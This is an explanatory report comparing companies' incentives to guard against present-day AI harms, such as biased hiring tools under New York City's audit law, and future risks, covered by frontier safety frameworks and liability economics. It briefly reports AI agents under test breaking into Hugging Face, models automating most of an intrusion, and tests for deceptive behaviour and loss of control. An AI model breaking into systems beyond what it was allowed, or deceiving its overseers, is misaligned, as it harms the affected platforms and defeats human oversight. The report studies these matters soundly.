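# Incentives behind AI safety practices for present-day harms and for future risks

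## The practices and pressures being compared

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) take precautions against two broad groups of harm. The first is harm that AI systems already cause, as when a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The second is possible future disasters, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help or operators losing control of an AI system. A common view holds that companies take better precautions against present harms because outside pressure forces them to. Injured people can sue, regulators can investigate, reporters can interview victims and customers can leave, whereas future disasters have not yet harmed anyone.

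### Present-day harm and future risk

A present-day harm is an injury or loss that AI systems already cause to identifiable people or groups, such as discrimination, defamation or self-harm that a chatbot encourages. A future risk is a large-scale harm that has not yet occurred but that more capable AI might cause, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. "Risk" here has its usual technical meaning, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. People disagree about how often present-day harms happen and who should answer for them, and in the case of future risks they also disagree about whether the harm will happen at all.

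Older writing on the subject uses the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for these issues, but both are misleading. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that "near-term" is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and slightly belittling to the people who work on these problems. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that writers sometimes use the terms for how advanced the technology is and sometimes for when its effects occur. The two can differ, since today's systems may well have effects decades from now.

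A present-day harm differs from a future risk in timing and evidence, but not necessarily in kind. Computer break-ins are the clearest example. In 2024 the interim report found that AI models could hack a very insecure website but apparently could not carry out cyber tasks of several steps that needed longer planning. In its successor, the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite an AI developer's disclosure of November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. They still knew of no attack that an AI system had run from start to finish by itself. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

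Emotional dependence on chatbots has also moved from an anticipated risk to an observed one, though there is less evidence for it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes people coming to rely on a chatbot as a companion or therapist, and classifies this as an "anticipated risk", a label for concerns whose likelihood needed further analysis. *The AI risk repository* (2024) records that a related taxonomy with the same lead author, Laura Weidinger, classified hate speech as observed and overreliance as anticipated. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed increased loneliness and less social contact. This pattern does not prove that the apps caused these changes. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found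 it hard to imagine that harm from overreliance would stay negligible or minor, given the problems already seen.

The border between present-day harms and future risks moves as events occur. A company can wait for a harm to appear and learn from the early cases if those cases are small. It cannot do this when the first case might be a mass-casualty attack, which is why anyone builds precautions in advance.

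### The practices on each side

Three practices represent the work on present-day harms. A bias audit tests whether an AI system's decisions or outputs differ between groups of people. An incident report, sent to an authority or entered in a public database, records an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is the main transparency document for large models and resembles the older, usually shorter model card, which the interim report counts among the documentation templates that AI developers have widely adopted.

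Each practice has a rough counterpart for future risks, mostly among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The counterpart of the bias audit is the dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could help someone do great damage. Some of these tests are exams. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Others are "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with the model and with, for instance, only the internet. Treaties and national security law hinder testing of the real task, so researchers often substitute a harmless one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Unlike the auditor of a hiring tool, who can count actual rejections, the tester of dangerous capabilities has to use a substitute to infer something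 about an attack that has not happened.

The counterpart to the ordinary incident report is the report of a critical safety incident, which a frontier developer would make if, for example, it lost control of a model or someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs. The system card's counterpart is the frontier safety framework, a frontier developer's written policy that ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic's policy, for example, defines a series of AI Safety Levels. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied the Level 3 safeguards although, according to Bengio and colleagues, its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the capabilities in question. Anthropic could not rule out that more testing would find such evidence, which was enough under its policy to apply the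 safeguards.

The pairing is loose. A system card describes an existing model, while a framework sets out commitments about future models, and a single system card may report both a bias test and a weapons test. The developer may test a model itself (a first-party evaluation), or someone independent of the developer may test it (a third-party evaluation). Outsiders can test a model's answers if they can send it questions ("black-box" access). According to the interim report, deeper methods need the model's parameters ("white-box" access), and companies increasingly keep their best models private.

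### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The standard measure in a bias audit of a hiring tool is the impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and that the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, and the impact ratio for women is

12% / 20% = 0.6.

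The usual benchmark in US employment law is 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal law against job discrimination. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which it shares with other agencies, the EEOC (2024) generally regards a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example selected 200 men, so it would have had to select 160 women to meet this benchmark.

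The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow for exceptions both below and above the 0.8 line. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool selects five men and three women, the ratio is again 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8, so a sample this small is weak evidence of adverse impact. With a thousand applicants of each sex, the gap of 8 percentage points is about five times the standard error (the typical size of chance variation, here about 1.6 points). A ratio above 0.8 may also not clear an employer. If a tool selects 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, but a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, and the agencies may still find adverse impact if the difference is practically as well as statistically significant.

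A low ratio shows a difference but does not by itself establish a breach of the law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The US Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) describes three steps in a claim. The claimant must first show the disparity. The employer must then justify the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that lacked the disparate effect and that the employer refused to adopt.

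The disparate impact doctrine suits AI better than a search for intent does. Amazon once built a tool to scan résumés and abandoned it after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs, partly because it compared candidates with the company's mostly male technical staff. This bias could arise without anyone intending it. A lawyer interviewed for The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* (2025) expected AI systems to discriminate more often through disparate impact than through intentional bias.

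The federal government has turned against both disparate impact and the four-fifths rule. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close nearly all pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines were unlawful, and OPM (2026), the federal personnel office, struck them from its own hiring regulations the following month. On October 16, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC sent a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, probably including the four-fifths rule. The guidelines stay in force until such a rule takes effect. Even without them, workers could still sue over disparate impact, because it comes from the statute, and auditors could still calculate the ratio.

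### Four pressures

Litigation exposes a company to damages if it loses and to the cost of its defence even if it wins. Regulation imposes a duty, set by a legislature or agency, with a penalty for companies that neglect it. Companies also have reputations to protect, because news of a failure can drive away users, staff or political allies. Finally, a company has a commercial interest in a precaution when a customer, insurer, investor or other business partner will pay for it or will not sign a contract without it.

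Commercial interest can also discourage safety practices. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves and that the pace of competition can favour speed over managing risk. Under the standard of financial materiality, a company must disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a harm that falls wholly on third parties may not meet that standard. Economists call such a harm an externality, which is a cost of a company's activity that falls on others and that the company does not pay. For example, the wages that a wrongly rejected job applicant loses are an externality until she sues and wins.

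Pressure does not always fall on the company that built the system. Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* (2023) summarises non-binding guidance that the EEOC issued in May 2023, under an earlier administration. The guidance held employers responsible for the adverse impact of hiring tools they had bought and did not let them rely on the vendor's own studies. In that situation, the law affects the vendor mainly through questions from its customers.

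Lawmakers can intervene before or after a harm occurs. Some rules require a precaution whether or not anyone has been harmed. New York City's bias audit law, for example, requires employers to have an automated hiring tool audited before they use it. Liability applies after a harm and makes the company that caused the loss pay for it, as in a disparate impact suit. A company that expects to pay will take care in advance, but only to the extent that it believes a claimant will come forward, prove what caused the loss and collect.

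Each method has a weakness that bears on future risks. Policymakers who write rules in advance must know what to require, and they face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. Under liability, a court can use the facts of an actual injury to settle what went wrong, but someone must first be injured, and the defendant must be able to pay. A company is judgment-proof when the damages a court would award exceed its assets and insurance. If an uninsured company worth $10 billion does $100 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth, and the prospect of the other $90 billion of damage gives its owners no financial reason to be careful.

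### Three answers

The question, then, is whether AI companies really do guard better against present-day harms than against future risks, and if they do, why.

Companies may choose safety precautions based more on their exposure to lawsuits, fines and lost business than on when a harm would occur. If so, they would give little attention to a present-day harm whose victims cannot sue, and more attention to a future risk once a regulator could fine them for ignoring it.

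Critics of the premise reply that it overstates what companies do about present-day harms, since a long-established practice can still be weak. The interim report noted that, despite extensive research, no reliable method fully removed discrimination from AI systems, and that internal politics could hinder companies' efforts to document their models. On this view, practices for present-day harms may have little advantage over those for future risks.

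The remaining answer is that precautions depend on whether a harm can be measured. An auditor can compute an impact ratio from a list of applicants in an afternoon, but no comparable list exists for a catastrophe. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which presents an industry consortium's standard safety test, describes future harms as more speculative and as hard to measure because they are novel. If difficulty of measurement is the main obstacle, a good test for a dangerous capability should lead to precautions even where nobody threatens to sue, and lawsuits should achieve rather little where no good test exists.

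## How far the practices have been developed on each side

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, as Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers there have had to comply since July 2023, and researchers and a state auditor have since examined the results. If legal pressure produces good precautions against present-day harms, it should have done so in New York.

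### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The notice includes instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer need not grant the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

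The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or in the outcome. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. Many tools score candidates instead, and the auditor then counts a score above the sample's median as a selection. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants score above the median, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75.

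Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating the law. The same figure might help someone sue under federal discrimination law, however.

Employers also have a lot of control over whether the law applies to them. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. Two companies could therefore rent the same résumé-scoring program and have different duties, because one lets the score outweigh everything else and the other gives it the same weight as an interview. Job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's view that the law doesn't cover its tool. Earlier research on the rule-making, discussed in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found that industry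 lobbying helped to shape this definition and to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. Job seekers cannot sue under the law. Enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants who don't know that a program scored them can't complain about it. The law places no duties on the vendors that build and train most of the tools.

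### How employers responded

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count across 391 employers was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students found the search frustrating and often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool.

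These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have put the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that should and don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers of hourly workers may behave differently.

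The published audits were very favourable. Wright and colleagues counted nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (They also write that 96% were above 0.8, which would leave about 15 below, still a small number.) Yet in interviews for a companion study, professional auditors of hiring tools said that many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

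Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider silence safer than a damaging audit. An employer that doesn't publish risks a modest city fine, but one that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring a much larger discrimination suit. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study could not test it because the researchers could not see unpublished audits. If it is right, the threat of litigation discourages disclosure here, and two of the pressures that supposedly favour precautions against present-day harms conflict. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact since 2025 has removed one likely litigant, but private claimants can still sue.

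The tools did worse in a later, larger collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues gathered every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure evasion. Of the collected audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The low ratios always involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

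The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. An audit that covers each sex, each racial group and each combination can easily contain 20 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 46% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

### The quality of the audits

Missing data makes many of the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40 of the 100 applicants who identify as Black, so the impact ratio is 0.8. Another 50 applicants do not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150,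 or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2.

In general, if a group has *n* known applicants of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Gerchick and colleagues divided these bounds by the rate of the most-selected group and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case because it assumes that every missing applicant belongs to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

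The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of real applicants' records when there are too few of those records, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results give no information about the tool. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their records, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same results in audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and the bank Citizens.

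The impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so it should never be higher than 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio that was. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports they had collected from 2023.

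Official enforcement corrected very little of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the Department. Gerchick and colleagues, writing earlier in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

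The Department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures, better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper, which sells compliance advice, tells employers that stricter enforcement may follow. So far, though, New York's experience supports the critics who say that a long-established practice can still be weak. The evidence has a large gap, because the public record omits tests that employers run privately, and the auditors' accounts of unpublished work suggest that employers do test some of their tools.

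### What developers report about present-day harms

Companies that train large models have more control over what a model does than employers, who mostly buy their hiring tools. These companies usually publish some kind of report when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 of these reports with 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly third-party studies and public leaderboards. It looked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

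Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report scored 0 if it left the subject out and 1 if it only mentioned it, for example by acknowledging that the model can be biased. It scored 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the result. The scale measures how much a developer disclosed, not whether the test was good or the model did well on it.

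Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers built the sample. They found third-party work by searching for each subject, and a paper about bias is unlikely to score 0 on bias, whereas a developer's report could score 0 on any subject it skipped. But the developers' average is low even without the comparison. Among the sampled providers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only 8% of developers' reports included anything about the people who label data and moderate content.

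Third parties can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a released model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer and its suppliers have the information needed to work out its carbon emissions or what its data workers earned. Third-party researchers also concentrate on popular models, especially American and Chinese ones, so less prominent models get little scrutiny from anyone.

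Reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, but gave only vague mentions for the most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average score for bias reporting was 1.4 to 1.5 in mid-2022 and 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, before rising to 1.09 in the third quarter. The 2022 figures rest on only four or five models per quarter. The decline is much clearer for environmental costs, where the average fell from 2 or more in mid-2022 to less than 0.3 throughout the first three quarters of 2025.

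The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One, from a for-profit developer, said evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Sensitive content was the best-covered subject, which interviewees attributed to companies' worry about the embarrassment of a toxic chatbot and to hate speech being easier to define and measure than bias.

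Ten interviews cannot establish how common these motives are, and a developer might still run bias tests that it no longer writes about. But the interviews do suggest that the common view groups present-day harms together too much. Developers report far more about hate speech in a chatbot's answers than about the wages of the people who moderate it, though both are present-day matters.

### Transparency more broadly

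The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model and how they build, sell and monitor it. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, range from the sources of training data to whether the company discloses incidents of misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average score was 40, down from 58 the year before and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

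The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies changed. Only nine of the indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for. The index also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and none of them scored above 32. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

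Still, some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. Meta's total score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

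The highest scores went to companies that sell mainly to other businesses. IBM received 95 points, the most in the index's history, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. The largest developers did worse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues conjecture that these five want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. They also note that scores vary widely between companies, which suggests that transparency depends mostly on how much each company prioritizes it rather than on industry-wide pressures.

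A company can rank high on transparency and still report little about harm. AI21 Labs came third in the transparency index, but Reuel and colleagues gave it 0 out of 3 for bias reporting on the models they examined. Many of the index's indicators concern data, computing power and business relationships, and its total score does not separate present-day harms from future risks.

The index identifies some weaknesses that affect tests for both present-day harms and future risks. Developers usually publish the results of risk tests but seldom publish the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model's training data included the questions, its score on a bias benchmark or a virology exam may reflect memorization more than fairness or ability.

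### Frameworks and tests for future risks

Precautions against future risks are newer. Anthropic published the first well-known frontier safety framework in September 2023, and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The group is small, but it includes most of the leading American developers, and its members adopted the practice before any law required it.

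The frameworks tend to cover the same few dangerous capabilities, usually including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer commits to testing new models for these capabilities and, where necessary, adding safeguards such as stronger security around the model's weights or filters that block answers about pathogens.

The company that writes a framework also interprets it, and can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, at least where no regulator holds the company to the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports an expert panel's view that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger levels. An employer in New York, by contrast, can decide that its tool falls outside Local Law 144 but cannot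 change the law.

System cards show what developers do under these frameworks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model released with its Level 3 safeguards, covers tests of the model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and do AI research on its own. It also reports on deceptive behaviour and political and discriminatory bias. The tests can affect what a company does before release. Wan and colleagues note that several companies said they had needed to add mitigations to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level. Outsiders can seldom verify how close a model came to being dangerous without the added mitigations.

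The contrast between these long weapons tests and the low scores for bias reporting does not quite show that developers care more about future risks. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out areas such as biosecurity, so their scale has no scores for dangerous-capability tests. A card could contain 50 pages on biological weapons and still lack the details needed to score a 3.

### Outside evaluators of frontier models

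Some independent organisations do test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues mention reports that developers produced with the UK government's AI Security Institute and with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that specialise in evaluating AI systems. This third-party testing for future risks works differently from third-party testing for bias.

A researcher can usually study bias in a released model without the developer's permission. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release requires the developer to hand over the model early, and often to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The developer therefore controls whether the evaluation happens and can influence its length and depth. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties evaluate their models before release. They also cite research that questions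 the independence of contracted evaluators and notes that these evaluators lack common standards. Auditors of hiring tools have a similar conflict of interest because the employer pays them, but Local Law 144 at least specifies what they must calculate and requires a public summary.

The broadest comparison of these practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that says it wants to create reputational pressure. The institute grades nine companies in six areas with help from an outside panel of experts. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. OpenAI received 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

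The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI the best grade for risk assessment, crediting the company's wide range of tests and its work with various external testers. Plans for the most extreme risks have looked much weaker than the tests. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered, all eight companies received a D or an F for "existential safety", the institute's category for plans to keep control of superhuman AI.

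The grades are judgements from an organisation whose chair, Max Tegmark, says that AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff. A panel that thought superhuman AI was far off might penalise companies less for having no plan for it. The overall grade also covers present-day harms, so Anthropic's C+ does not mean that its precautions against future risks are mediocre. The low grades for existential safety are more informative, because they cover only future risks and because companies with very different overall records all did badly.

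### Comparing the two sides

Precautions against present-day harms are further developed than those against future risks in measurement and outside scrutiny, though not in every sense. The impact ratio has an agreed definition, even if auditors sometimes misapply it, and any researcher can test a released model for stereotypes. For future risks, testers have to rely on substitutes for the real danger and on the developer's cooperation.

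Frontier developers do not obviously put more effort into practices for present-day harms than into those for future risks. Companies that publish frameworks for biological weapons have reported less about bias over time. A fair comparison would measure how much money and staff time a single developer spends on each group of harms, and how much delay it accepts. None of these studies had that information. Comparing New York's employers with OpenAI or Anthropic is a poor substitute, because an employer that rents a hiring tool and a company that trains a frontier model differ in much more than the harms they guard against.

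Enforcement is not clearly stronger for present-day harms. New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools allows fines, but the city hardly enforced it in the first two years. Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, although California and the European Union have since passed laws that cover frontier developers.

| Practice | Existence | Detail | Independence | Enforcement |
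|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits of hiring tools (present-day harms) | Mandatory in New York City; 44 reports found by November 2024 | Standard ratios, often with missing data | Outside auditor, whom the employer hires | Fines available; weak enforcement up to mid-2025 |
| Developers' reports on bias and other social impacts (present-day harms) | Common but patchy | Average of 0.77 out of 3 | Many third-party studies, except where only the developer has the data | Largely voluntary |
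| Frontier safety frameworks (future risks) | 12 companies published or updated one in 2025 | Capability levels and matching safeguards | Developer writes and interprets its own | Began as voluntary; some legal duties now |
| Dangerous-capability tests (future risks) | Usual at leading developers | Results public, methods hard to reproduce | Some third-party tests, with the developer's consent | Mostly through the developer's own framework |

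## The view that companies guard against harms they can be made to pay for

In the standard economic account, a company takes a precaution only if it costs less than the fines, damages and lost business that the company expects to avoid. Companies would therefore guard well against harms whose victims can make them pay and poorly against other harms, whether present or future. For example, New York City hardly enforced its bias audit law in the first two years, so employers could ignore it at little cost, and economists would expect them to do so.

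This account starts from the idea of an externality, which the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou developed more than a century ago. Factories in Pigou's time sold their goods at a profit while their smoke damaged the health of people nearby. The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies, which stand to collect much of the revenue from more capable systems while other people suffer the harm from lost jobs, cyberattacks or AI-assisted biological weapons. A court can correct an externality by making the factory's owners pay for the damage from its smoke, which gives them a reason to fit a filter.

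### When liability fails to deter

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when this correction fails. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives two reasons why liability might not deter a company: it may be unable to pay for the harm it does, or nobody may sue it. The choice between liability and safety regulation also depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the danger, and on what each system costs to run. His companion article, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that either method could be better, because regulators lack knowledge of the risk and companies sometimes escape paying, and that using both together is generally best.

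A company is most likely to escape a lawsuit when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a chatbot's false answers cost ten million people $20 each, the total loss is $200 million, but few of those people would hire a lawyer over $20. A worker rejected by a biased hiring tool may not learn of the bias until years later, if ever. The victim of a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether an AI model wrote it, or which company made the model.

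Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies and individuals that are judgment-proof. In his model, *x* is what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*,

which is the cost of care plus the expected loss. Suppose the company must pay for any accident it causes, a rule called strict liability, but its assets *A* are smaller than *L*. If it weighs gains and losses only by their average size, it minimises

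*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*

instead. It takes only as much care as it would if no accident could ever do more than *A* in damage. If *A* is small enough, it takes no care at all.

For example, suppose a company with $40 million in assets could cause a $100 million accident. A precaution that costs $1 million would cut the chance of the accident from 3% to 1%. The precaution is worth $2 million to society (2% of $100 million), so the company ought to take it. But it saves the company only $0.8 million (2% of $40 million), so under strict liability the company would not take it.

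The company behaves better under a negligence rule, which makes it pay only if it took too little care. If it takes the precaution, it owes nothing even when an accident happens. Spending $1 million on the precaution now saves it its entire expected payment of $1.2 million (3% of $40 million). Shavell therefore found that the judgment-proof problem is less pronounced under negligence than under strict liability. With less than about $33 million in assets, however, this company would still skip the precaution under either rule.

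Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take up an activity that society would be better off without. Shavell's example, which concerns companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI developer similarly has to decide both how carefully to test a model and whether to release it at all. In Shavell's model, the court knows the right level of care. A court would struggle to set that level for a frontier AI model, since developers seldom publish enough about their tests for an outsider to repeat them.

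### Two harms of equal expected size

The part of a harm that a company expects to pay for depends on two things: the chance *r* that the victims sue and win, and the share of the damages that the company can afford. If the harm has probability *p*, the expected payment is

*p* × *r* × (*L* or *A*, whichever is smaller).

Suppose an AI company worth $800 billion causes a thousand injuries a year, each with a loss of $5 million, for a total harm of $5 billion. If half the victims win full compensation, the company pays $2.5 billion. Now suppose its models also create a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is again $5 billion a year, but the company can pay at most $800 billion. If the victims have a 50% chance of recovering anything, the company expects to pay 0.1% × 50% × $800 billion, or $0.4 billion a year.

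The company therefore expects to pay 50 cents for each dollar of harm from the injuries and 8 cents for each dollar of expected harm from the disaster. If it could halve either harm for $1 billion a year, it would save $1.25 billion by reducing the injuries and only $0.2 billion by reducing the expected harm from the disaster. A company that cared only about money would pay for only the first precaution, although society would gain $2.5 billion from each.

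A present-day harm can count for even less in this calculation than the disaster does. Suppose the company also costs 100 million people $50 each, and only 2% of them recover their money.

| Harm | Expected harm per year | Chance of recovery | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 injuries of $5 million each | $5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster | $5 billion | 50%, up to $800 billion | $0.4 billion |
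| 100 million losses of $50 each | $5 billion | 2% | $0.1 billion |

In this example, a present-day harm gives the company a weaker reason for care than the disaster does if the victims' recovery rate is below 8%. The theory therefore supports the common claim about present and future harms only when victims of the present-day harm have a realistic chance of compensation.

The $800 billion and $5 trillion figures come from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026). Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. The company would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage, so Ball thinks it has "little incentive" to avoid such a disaster if doing so costs money today.

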